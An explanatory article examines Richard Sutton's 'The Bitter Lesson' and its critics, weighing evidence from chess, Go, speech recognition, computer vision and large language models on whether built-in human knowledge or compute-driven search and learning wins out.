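# Can debates over AI research strategy be settled by theorems and evidence?

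## What do AI researchers disagree about when they argue over strategy?

A research strategy in artificial intelligence (AI) is a policy about which kind of method a field, laboratory or researcher should put effort into. Researchers have long disagreed about two broad kinds. Some build human knowledge of a subject into the system, such as the grammar of a language or the principles of good chess. Others prefer general methods, which are not designed for one subject and improve with more computing power. The best-known case for general methods is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019).

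In practice, AI researchers disagree about how to spend money and time. Suppose a laboratory has $10 million to develop a speech recogniser. It can rent more chips and buy more recordings, or it can pay phoneticians and engineers to build their knowledge of speech sounds into the program. It can also split the budget, but money spent on chips can't be spent on phoneticians.

Large AI companies spend most of their money on computing. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent about $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on computing for research and development, $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Z.ai, a much smaller Chinese developer, spent $312 million in the first half of that year, including $183 million on research computing and $72 million on staff. At both companies, and at a third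 called Minimax, computing cost more than everything else combined, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. Staff account for a larger share of the cost of developing a single model. For a few leading models, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts research staff, including their company shares, at 29–49% of the total, computing hardware at 47–64% and energy at 2–6%.

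These figures compare spending on computing with spending on staff, which is not quite the same as comparing computing with knowledge. A linguist who writes grammar rules and an engineer who makes chips run faster both count as staff, but only the linguist builds in knowledge of a subject. Preparing training data also takes a great deal of labour, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, and so does refining a model after its initial training. A company's accounts therefore give only a rough idea of its research strategy.

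### The terms of the dispute

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Bengio and colleagues also use the word for chips, software and data centres. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that training the language models they studied takes about six operations for each parameter and each token. A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a token is a word or a piece of a word. By this estimate, training a model with one billion parameters on ten billion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 17 hours on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

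Search and learning are the two main ways of turning compute into performance. In search, a program generates possibilities and checks where each one leads. If every chess position offers 30 legal moves, looking one move ahead for each side means examining 900 positions, and looking two moves ahead for each side means examining 810,000. A faster machine can look further ahead without anyone adding knowledge about chess. In learning, a program adjusts its parameters to fit examples. A spam filter can start with arbitrary weights on words and adjust them after every email it misclassifies, so nobody has to list suspicious words. Large language models also learn this way, and their basic training task is to predict the next token in a huge body of text. After "the cat sat on the", for example, a model should give "mat" a high probability.

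Examples alone never determine what a learner should conclude. After 2, 4, 6, the rule "add two" gives 8, while the rule "add the last two numbers" gives 10, and both rules fit the first three numbers. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another. Designers can build it in deliberately, as they do with convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition. Such a network applies the same small pattern detector at every position in a picture, so what it learns about a cat's ear in the left corner also applies in the right. The design builds in knowledge about pictures in general rather than about cats.

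Built-in knowledge is also different from specialisation, because a laboratory can apply a very general method to a narrow problem. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts Sutton's view and still recommends specialised systems. Its example is protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape. As compute grows, the designers of a folding system need to know less about proteins, but the system still benefits from working only on proteins.

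A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to compute, data or model size. A common form is

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where L is the error (researchers call it the loss), C is the compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, A is a constant, and the exponent α sets how quickly the error falls. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without a floor to their language models and found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. To halve the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, about a million times as much. The improvement is slow but very regular: the fit held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. Kaplan and colleagues added that the curve must flatten at some point, since the loss cannot reach zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text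 on deep learning, likewise treats a scaling law as a local empirical model and not as a universal theorem, because different experimental conditions can give different slopes.

A scaling law also describes only one method at different sizes. Researchers have to measure how a rival method with more built-in knowledge scales before they can tell whether it does better or worse at a given budget.

### Sutton's argument

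Sutton begins with the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Yet most researchers, he says, have worked as if the compute available to them were fixed. If it were, human knowledge would be one of the few ways left to improve a system. But far more compute becomes available in a little more time than a typical research project takes, so researchers can also improve a system by using more compute.

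Recent prices support this premise. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023 (plausible range 36% to 66%). At that rate, a fixed budget buys 3.3 times as much compute after three years and about 54 times as much after ten. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of chips arrived. The largest laboratories now gain more compute from higher spending than from falling prices. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Sutton's essay does not discuss budgets. A company can stop raising its budget well before chips stop getting cheaper, so spending and chip prices need separate forecasts.

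Next comes the history. Sutton draws on computer chess, the board game Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and sums up the pattern in four observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researcher finds it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress by this route levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
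4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton concludes from these observations that general methods that exploit computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin", though it is unclear how anyone could test a claim about what is "ultimately" most effective. Much of the argument depends on the third observation. If built-in knowledge merely stopped helping after a while, a researcher could add it now and easily remove it later. Sutton gives reasons why this tends not to happen. Time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other, people become attached to the approach they have invested in, and hand-made knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale. These are claims about how researchers and their programs behave, and Sutton concedes that the two approaches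 "need not run counter to each other".

The essay ends with advice based on a new argument, which does not depend on the price of chips. Sutton holds that the contents of minds are endlessly complex because the world is. He concludes that researchers should stop building in their own simple ideas of space, objects, other agents or symmetries, and build in only "meta-methods" that can discover and represent such things. A researcher could accept this argument but doubt that compute will keep getting cheaper, or accept everything Sutton says about compute and still think that a few simple ideas, such as the convolution he finds in modern vision systems, are worth building in.

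### Four claims in one lesson

The phrase "the bitter lesson" covers a description of what happened, an explanation of why, a forecast and a piece of advice. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, the statistician Galit Shmueli (2010) separates the first three for statistical models and observes that researchers often conflate explanation with prediction. In the debate over AI strategy, people also mix in advice, though someone can accept any one of the four claims without the others.

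The description is the most modest of them. The writer Michael Nielsen, in rough notes on the essay, summarises Sutton as saying that the expert-knowledge approach "gets beaten again and again" by brute-force computation. To support this, a historian would need records of which systems competed, what knowledge each contained, how much compute each used and which performed best. The historian would also need a rule for choosing cases. Sutton calls his four cases "some of the most prominent", and famous victories can make a pattern look more regular than it was across all the projects researchers tried.

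A longer list of victories would not show what caused them, because data sets, training techniques and the number of researchers all grew over the same decades as compute. To test what would have happened otherwise, researchers could run an old method on modern hardware, run a modern method on the compute of 1995, or give two systems the same compute and data and vary only the built-in knowledge. Shmueli notes that designed experiments like these are the proper way to test a causal claim, but that social scientists mostly rely on associations in observational data. Arguments from AI's history usually rely on such associations too.

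Researchers can also agree on why a method flourished and still disagree about whether using it was a mistake. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that symbolic methods, which reason with explicit rules, dominated computer science for so long because memory, processing power and data were scarce, so researchers had to simplify the world drastically before they could compute anything about it. The paper agrees with Sutton that the supply of compute shaped which methods flourished, but it treats the use of symbolic methods as a reasonable response to scarcity, whereas Sutton sees a repeated mistake.

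A forecast says which methods will do better on future tasks with future amounts of compute. Its natural test is a record of predictions that somebody wrote down beforehand, with dates. A correct explanation helps less here than one might expect, and Shmueli gives the mathematical reason. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

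Noise is the part of prediction error that no model can remove. Bias is the error from using the wrong kind of model, and estimation variance is the error from fitting it on a limited sample. Someone who wants to explain tries to eliminate bias, while someone who wants to predict tries to minimize the total error. If the true model has no bias but an estimation variance of 4, and a cruder model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, the cruder model predicts better because its avoidable error is 2 rather than 4. So a simple trend line may forecast AI progress well even if its author has no idea what drives that progress. Equally, Sutton could be right about why search and learning won in the past, and the forecast could still fail if compute stopped getting cheaper or the useful data ran out. Developers are already acting on this kind of forecast by announcing hundreds of billions of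 dollars of spending on data centres. Bengio and colleagues describe this spending as a bet that computing power will remain important, but they think progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically.

Advice differs from the other three because it depends on what somebody wants. In *Science and Human Values* (1960), the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that "Do M" can often be rewritten as "if you want goal G, M will lead to it, or will probably lead to it". Scientists can test a conditional of that form like any other empirical claim, but they cannot test whether anyone ought to pursue G. Hempel quotes the economist Gunnar Myrdal's view that a practical conclusion follows "only when there is at least one valuation among the premises".

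Sutton's essay includes a premise about goals near the end: "We want AI agents that can discover like we can". A hospital that wants a reliable scan reader by next spring has a different goal, and it has reason to build in human knowledge because, as Sutton observes, this always helps in the short term. The best plan also depends on resources. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Minimax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even if the three companies agreed on every fact about the past and every forecast about the field, the best plan for each might still differ.

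People on both sides treat these claims as one. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a work on efficient model design, describes how Sutton's essay gave rise to a popular belief that "Scale Is All You Need". It objects that scale alone is not enough to explain recent progress or to guide future research. This is a fair objection to the slogan, which goes further than the essay. Sutton wrote that compute helps once researchers have found a good way to use it. But the objection combines a claim about the past with a claim about the future, and evidence for one need not support the other. Scale might account for most of the past decade's progress and have little more to contribute, or it might account for only a modest part and still be the best thing to buy next year because chips have become so cheap.

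A theorem shows what follows from stated assumptions. It might establish that one kind of method must overtake another under certain conditions, but someone would then have to check whether real data and machines meet those conditions. An experiment can compare two methods directly, but only with the amounts of compute available to a laboratory today, and Sutton's conclusion is about much larger amounts.

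## Why do researchers draw opposite lessons from the same history?

Sutton's critics mostly agree with him about which systems won in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, but disagree with him about why. Papers by the engineers who built those systems support parts of both explanations.

### Chess

In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Sutton attributes the win to "massive, deep search". He says most computer-chess researchers had been trying to give programs a human understanding of the game, and they took the result badly.

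Deep Blue searched on an enormous scale. People usually quote its speed as 200 million positions a second. Three of its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), report in *Deep Blue* that it searched about 100 million a second in sharp tactical positions and close to 200 million in quiet ones, with an average of 126 million over the longer searches of the 1997 match. In three minutes it could examine every line of play about 12 moves deep, counting each player's moves separately, and it followed the most forcing lines further.

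A search also needs a way to judge the positions where it stops. Deep Blue scored them with an evaluation function that used more than 8,000 features, such as king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces. Nielsen picks out the rule for rooks. A rook is stronger on a file (a column of the board) with no pawns in its way. Deep Blue's designers gave the rook about half the value of an open file when the pawn in its way was "levering", meaning that it might capture an enemy pawn and so move onto the next file, clearing the rook's path. They considered this rule critical in the second game of the match.

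The team added this kind of knowledge even when it slowed the machine. An earlier IBM machine, Deep Thought 2, could not recognise when the two players' bishops were on opposite colours, which makes a draw much more likely. The engineers added this and similar features in software, which slowed the whole system. In February 1996 the first version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2. Before the rematch the team more than doubled the number of chess chips. But according to Campbell and colleagues, the team thought the search was already acceptable and spent "the vast majority" of its time on the evaluation function. Some of the new features addressed weaknesses exposed by Kasparov and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

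Nielsen therefore calls Deep Blue a hybrid of expert knowledge and massive search. A defender of Sutton can reply that other programs had chess knowledge too, while Deep Blue searched orders of magnitude more positions than earlier research systems. Setting the relative weights of Deep Blue's 8,000 features was also difficult, which fits Sutton's complaint that hand-made knowledge complicates a system.

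Twenty years later DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, removed the expert knowledge. Its program AlphaZero started from the rules and random play. A neural network estimated which moves in each position were promising and who was likely to win. A search used those estimates to choose moves, and the network then trained to predict both the search's choices and the final result. Better estimates led to better searches, which gave the network better examples to learn from. After 44 million games against itself, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, which still scored positions with hand-made features. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

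AlphaZero's win over Stockfish is Sutton's best evidence from chess, but AlphaZero searched far less than Stockfish, examining about 80,000 positions a second compared with about 70 million. Most of AlphaZero's compute went into training, where 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated practice games for nine hours, which would have taken a single chip about five years. The two programs also played on different hardware, so the match did not compare them at equal compute.

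Stockfish's developers then adopted part of the idea. In 2020 they added a small neural network that evaluates positions, and in 2024 they released a version with no hand-made evaluation. They kept its traditional search, which includes many shortcuts specific to chess. Sutton's supporters can cite the removal of the hand-made evaluation as evidence for their view, while his critics can cite the continued use of those shortcuts. Silver and colleagues themselves thought some of Stockfish's techniques would probably have made AlphaZero stronger.

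### Go

In Sutton's account, the pattern recurred in Go 20 years later. Researchers put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, and the effort proved "irrelevant, or worse" once someone applied search effectively at scale. He says learning from self-play also mattered.

Go was much harder to search than chess. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves rather than 80. Human knowledge of Go was also harder to write down. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on AI and games, no scientist found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn from recorded games or from self-play. *Learning to Play* also reports that hand-tailored programs had worked well in chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. So Go may show that built-in knowledge fails where experts can't express what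 they know, which is a narrower lesson than Sutton's.

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo relied heavily on human play. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict strong players' next moves. The network chose the human move 57.0% of the time with extra input features, and 55.7% with only the board and the recent moves. The team found that small gains in accuracy produced large gains in playing strength.

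AlphaGo then improved through self-play. The improved network beat the one that imitated humans in more than 80% of games when neither used search. In the full program, which did use search, the network that imitated humans worked better, so human games were still useful at this stage. Silver and colleagues suggest this was because human players consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play had trained the other network to pick the single best one.

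DeepMind's next two programs used less:

| Built into the program | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network design matched to the board's grid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rotations and reflections of the board | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human games | Yes | No | No |
| Hand-made features | Yes | No | No |

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report a more informative comparison. They trained a network of the same design on human games instead of self-play. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. This comes close to a controlled experiment, and human knowledge gave an early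 advantage that did not last, as Sutton would expect.

The experiment removed human games but still relied on human design. In a second test, the team trained four networks on the same fixed set of games. Switching to a residual network, a design from image recognition, raised AlphaGo's Elo rating by more than 600 points. Combining two networks into one added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point advantage should win about 97% of games. Neither change used knowledge of Go, so Sutton can count both as better learning methods, though people still had to invent them.

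AlphaZero also did without the symmetries of the board. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, and AlphaGo Zero used this fact to turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero did not do this, and it still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. Sutton's essay lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in, so this result supports his view. But AlphaZero had trained on 21 million games and its opponent on 4.9 million. The extra games may have made up for the missing symmetries, in which case building them in had reduced the number of games needed, and DeepMind could leave them out because it was able to generate more games.

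### Speech recognition

Sutton's account simplifies the early history of speech recognition. He describes a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, while others used newer statistical methods that needed far more computation. He says the statistical methods won.

In 1971 a study group under the AI pioneer Allen Newell recommended that researchers apply many more kinds of knowledge to speech, at six levels from acoustics to meaning. It also proposed building, within five years, a system that would accept connected speech from many speakers, handle a 1,000-word vocabulary within a restricted grammar, make semantic errors on fewer than 10% of sentences, and use about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. The last condition fixed the amount of compute in advance, which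 is close to the habit Sutton criticises.

Hearsay-II, a speech recognition system from Carnegie Mellon University, divided knowledge among separate modules, which posted and checked guesses in a shared workspace. Dragon, which James and Janet Baker developed there in 1974, used a hidden Markov model, the statistical method in Sutton's account. This model treats speech as a chain of hidden states, such as the successive sounds in a word. It assigns a probability to each step in the chain and to each piece of signal a state might produce. The program then looks for the chain that best explains the recording.

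Harpy met the target in 1976, according to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*. Its designers put the permitted sentences and the pronunciation of each word into one large network, an approach they took from Dragon. Harpy then used beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial interpretations at each step. Hearsay-II also finished among the best. So hand-built knowledge and efficient search won the competition, but statistical methods took over in the 1980s, and deep learning followed in the 2010s.

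This correction is compatible with Sutton's account. He counts search as one of the two general methods, and he says the wider change in language processing came "gradually over decades". But Harpy's search was useful only because people had built a network for it to search. Later statistical recognisers also kept much human knowledge, including speech sounds and pronunciation dictionaries, and engineers removed most of it only once deep networks could replace it.

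Darwiche (2017), a computer scientist, offered another explanation for successes in speech, translation and vision. He credited more data, more computing power and better statistics, but argued that the field had also changed its measures of success, largely without noticing. Many applications fell short of AI's original ambitions but were still good enough to sell. Speech recognition fits this description fairly well. The 1971 target was based on errors of meaning, while later researchers mostly counted wrongly transcribed words, and a statistical system can do well on the second measure without understanding what anyone said. The argument is somewhat weaker now than in 2017, because current AI systems can both transcribe spoken questions and answer them.

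### Computer vision

Sutton says that early vision researchers looked for edges, simple solid shapes called generalised cylinders, or SIFT features. SIFT is a hand-designed procedure that finds distinctive points in a picture and describes each by the pattern of light and dark around it. The descriptions still work if the object is turned or further away. "But today all this is discarded", Sutton writes. He says today's networks keep "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", yet perform far better.

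The best-known turning point is the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to label photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network whose top five guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the pictures. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, missed 26.2%. Sutton is right that learned features beat hand-designed ones here, and researchers soon gave up on features like SIFT for this task.

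The word "only" in his description is more questionable. Because convolution reuses one detector across the whole picture, a detector for patches of 3 by 3 pixels needs only nine weights. In a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, a layer with a separate detector for each position would need about 90,000 weights and would have to learn to recognise an edge separately at thousands of positions. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima described a network that recognised patterns regardless of their position. It took about 30 years before there was enough compute and data for convolution to beat the alternatives, but that doesn't show that compute would have been enough without convolution.

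Data is a third candidate. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore* describes a talk in which the vision researcher Alexei Efros called data the "unsung hero" of the AI revolution. He compared AI to the folk tale of stone soup, in which villagers contribute all the food but still believe the soup came from stones. ImageNet's creators had paid people to label millions of pictures, and without those labels the 2012 network would have had nothing to learn from. Sutton mentions huge training sets in his paragraph on speech, but he treats learning as a way to use compute and says little about where the examples come from.

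Researchers in the field have moved in Sutton's direction. A study of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a leading vision conference, found "a strong adherence" to his principles, according to the encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson*. Published papers are good evidence of what researchers chose to do, but researchers may have followed the lesson because it was right, because it was fashionable, or because chips had become cheap.

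Sutton's supporters can reasonably answer that convolution is one simple idea, that it applies to Go boards and sound recordings as well as photographs, and that newer vision networks called transformers build in less of it. Researchers can test whether a vision system does better with or without convolution by comparing the two directly.

### The critics' replies

Brooks argues that machine learning has moved human work rather than eliminated it. People design convolutional networks so that they don't have to learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. People also choose the architecture and training method for each problem and label the data. His example is a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, he says, because they know stop signs are red, and their vision corrects for changes in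 lighting. Engineers could build in a similar correction or collect more labelled pictures until the network learned one. Brooks thinks the second option also builds in knowledge, and calls it "sleight of hand" to say otherwise.

He also wants to count electricity, carbon emissions and the price of training runs that only very large companies can afford. When he wrote, the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses about 20. He added that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, was slowing.

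Sutton's side can answer that each problem now takes much less human work. The rule about levering pawns is useful only in chess, while a good training algorithm has to be invented only once and works for thousands of tasks. Compute has also kept getting cheaper. Brooks cited computer architects who thought the doubling time for computation on a chip was heading towards 20 years, or about 3.5% growth a year. By Epoch AI's measure, performance per dollar has grown many times faster than that since 2023. But some of that gain comes from chips designed specifically for neural networks, and Brooks would count their design as human ingenuity too.

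The computer scientist Shimon Whiteson replied to Sutton on Twitter in March 2019. He agreed that researchers had thrown out many hand-made ideas, but argued that the successes Sutton celebrates depended on ideas that survived, such as convolution. Counting only the discarded ideas makes built-in knowledge look worse than it was. Sutton's best answer is that the surviving ideas tend to be very general, and that an idea may look essential only until someone with more compute drops it, as AlphaZero did with the symmetries of Go. Whiteson's point still matters to researchers choosing a method today, because the most useful ideas now may be ones that will survive.

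Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, raised two objections. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he disputed DeepMind's claim that its Go programs started from a blank slate, since their designers had built in a sophisticated search procedure and a network suited to the board. In 2020 he added that board games are closed domains with fixed, known rules. A program can play millions of games and get an accurate result for each, but a doctor can't treat the same patient a million times to see which drug works.

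The second objection is strong for chess and Go, where plentiful practice under exact rules clearly helped. It is weaker for speech and vision, which are open-ended and make up half of Sutton's cases. DeepMind later relaxed one of the conditions with MuZero, which learned its own model of how each game works and used that model for its search. But MuZero still practised in games, with clear scores and unlimited attempts.

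The machine-learning researcher Max Welling took a middle position in *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* (2019). He started from the trade-off between bias and variance. A designer with enough data can leave out assumptions and have the program learn from the data, but when data is scarce, human knowledge has to fill the gaps. For Welling, Go is an easy case because its rules give a program a perfect simulator, and therefore as much data as it can process. Driving is harder because there are few examples of rare and dangerous situations. Sutton could accept all of this and reply that data sets and simulators keep growing, so fewer problems should need human assumptions over time. Nobody knows how fast that need will shrink for problems like driving, or whether some situations will always be too rare to learn from data alone.

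### Where the disagreement comes from

People on the two sides use the word "knowledge" differently. In their paper on AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues offer a usable test: domain knowledge is whatever engineers would have to replace before the program could learn a different game. By that test, the rules and symmetries of Go are domain knowledge, while the learning algorithm and the residual network are not. Brooks would include all of them, because people had to think of them. The test would also count as domain knowledge the move generator on the chip in Deep Blue, Sutton's first example. Campbell and colleagues call this grid of circuits "effectively a silicon chessboard". It gave Deep Blue much of its speed and worked only for chess. Sutton mentions the "special hardware" but still counts the machine as a win for a general method.

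Researchers also draw different lessons because they choose different cases. Sutton took prominent examples from AI, and Nielsen objects that nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator. For factoring large integers, he says, human mathematical insight has brought far more progress than faster chips. Nielsen thinks that excluding these examples because they aren't AI would define the objection away, since people tend to call a problem AI precisely when hand-written methods have trouble with it. He also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in particle physics are almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the right symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies mainly where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically, which would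 explain why Go supports Sutton so well.

Researchers also draw different lessons because they have different time horizons in mind. Sutton expects the extra compute to arrive soon after a typical project ends, but in chess it took 20 years to get from Deep Blue to AlphaZero, and the strongest programs used hand-made evaluation throughout. Someone who wanted to build the best chess program of 2005 was right to hire grandmasters, even though that work was mostly obsolete by 2020. Sutton and Nielsen can agree on both facts and still give different advice, because Nielsen is thinking about the next five or ten years.

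The costs of different systems are hard to compare because each system needs different resources at different stages. Stockfish examined nearly 900 times as many positions per second as AlphaZero, but AlphaZero needed thousands of chips for its training. Deep Blue needed little training of this kind, but it took years of work by engineers and chess experts. To say which approach was cheaper, someone would have to put a price on the computing and the labor, and the answer would change with wages and chip prices.

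The largest gap in the evidence is the missing counterfactual. Between the two matches with Kasparov, IBM changed both the evaluation function and the hardware. The 1996 machine had about 6,400 features and 216 chips, and the 1997 machine had more than 8,000 features and 480 faster chips. Kasparov never played a version with only one of these changes. Nobody can tell from two six-game matches how much each change contributed, or whether Kasparov simply played worse the second time.

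Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, but says he has no evidence for this. There is a little evidence from NeuroChess, a 1995 program that also used a neural network to learn to evaluate positions and won only 13% of its games against the ordinary program GnuChess. But NeuroChess relied on 175 hand-made features and a different kind of search, so its results are weak evidence of how AlphaZero's method would have done at the time.

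## Do large language models confirm the bitter lesson?

Many researchers have cited Sutton's essay as a reason to build ever larger language models. Sutton disagrees, because he thinks these models depend too heavily on human knowledge and expects a different kind of system to replace them.

Both sides can cite the way developers train language models as evidence. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in text, which they call pre-training. They then collect people's judgements of the model's answers and train it to give the answers people prefer. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. For example, a model might write 50 solutions to a maths problem, and the training then makes the steps in the correct solutions more likely. Every stage uses a lot of compute, but also text, judgements or problems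 that people produced.

### The case that they do

Linguists spent decades describing grammar, and developers of language models wrote none of it into their systems. A model still learns that "the keys to the cabinet are missing" is better English than "the keys to the cabinet is missing", because the distinction helps it predict the next word.

In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton said he hadn't expected neural networks to be so effective at language, which "seemed different". He recalled that researchers used to call search and learning "weak" methods because they relied only on general principles, while "strong" methods drew on human knowledge. In his view, the weak methods "have just totally won".

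Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, goes further. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, he described his 2017 document "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he argued that clever new techniques matter little compared with about seven ingredients. These include compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and an objective that keeps working at larger scales. The rest concern numerical stability. Amodei considers this basically the same hypothesis as Sutton's.

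Amodei's main example is the change from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of web pages and began to do things nobody had taught it. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could roughly continue the pattern, which amounts to a simple regression. But GPT-2 was also more than ten times larger than GPT-1, so the example can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of broader text. Two of Amodei's seven ingredients also concern data, which was written by people.

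### Human knowledge in the training data

In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), the language researcher Anna Rogers argues that Sutton's warning against researchers using their own knowledge of a subject doesn't cover knowledge that reaches the system through its training data. A linguist who writes a rule for English plurals ignores the warning, but a model can learn plurals from novels without anyone ignoring it. Similarly, the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek joked that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist, but it still learned from human speech.

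Rogers separates two readings of the bitter lesson. The hard reading is that scale is all you need. The soft reading is that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation. She doubts that many language researchers hold the hard reading, because large models still make factual errors and can confuse input text with instructions. She mainly disputes the soft reading. She thinks language models may work because of the amount of human data they use, and that scaling has increased the field's dependence on human knowledge.

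Rogers blames the analogy with chess and Go, where programs can generate their own practice. People have to write text first, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Developers therefore put a lot of work into selecting text. They may train models on different mixtures and keep the one that scores best on chosen benchmarks. Rogers compares this to the older practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, except that engineers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern.

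Examples cover common patterns well but rare ones badly. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. If "the" appears 60,000 times in a million words, the 10,000th word on the list appears about six times. Any large sample will therefore include the common patterns but miss some rare ones, and developers don't know which.

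Text written by other models is one possible way around the shortage. Rogers says in her slides that it can teach form but not content, since a model can generate more examples of what a summary looks like but can't make up the facts. Sutton also rejects synthetic data, calling it "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Javed, his former student and business partner, asked who would generate the data if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that newer self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators and correct them whenever they didn't match real roads.

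These arguments show that people are still needed, but not how much of the improvement comes from people and how much from compute. Rogers also limits her conclusion to subjects where human knowledge is a large part of what a system has to model. A program that proves theorems can check its own work, so it needs less from people than one that explains tax law.

Whether this counts against Sutton depends on whether knowledge in the training data is built-in knowledge. The AlphaGo Zero team's test for domain knowledge is what engineers would have to replace for a new task. Training text is domain knowledge by this test, since a developer who wanted a model of protein sequences could keep much of the algorithm but would need new data. On this view, a language model resembles AlphaGo more than AlphaZero. But the same test would disqualify half of Sutton's original cases, speech recognition and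 computer vision, which he counted as victories for general methods even though the systems learned from data that people had transcribed or labelled.

### Sutton's answer

Sutton gave Patel a mixed answer about whether language models bear out his essay. They use massive computation, he said, but they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He called them "in some ways" a classic case of the bitter lesson. Adding more human knowledge improves them, which feels good, but he expects systems that learn from experience to perform much better and scale further. If that happens, he said, it will be another case of methods that rely on human knowledge eventually being outperformed.

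Sutton uses "experience" to mean a continuous stream of actions, observations and rewards. A robot that pushes a cup and sees it fall learns what happens when it pushes cups, whereas a language model learns what a person would probably write about a cup, which Sutton doesn't accept as a model of the world. He also objects that a language model in use gets no feedback from the world about whether it was right, and that its parameters stay fixed even when the reply it receives is surprising. Patel pointed out that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different, because working out the consequences of assumptions is a kind of computation, whereas the physical world has to be learned.

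Rogers sees a practical problem with learning from the real world. If a company trained its customer service chatbot this way, customers would suffer from the chatbot's mistakes. Sutton often uses animals as examples, and they also suffer from their mistakes, but a company is accountable for the mistakes its chatbot makes.

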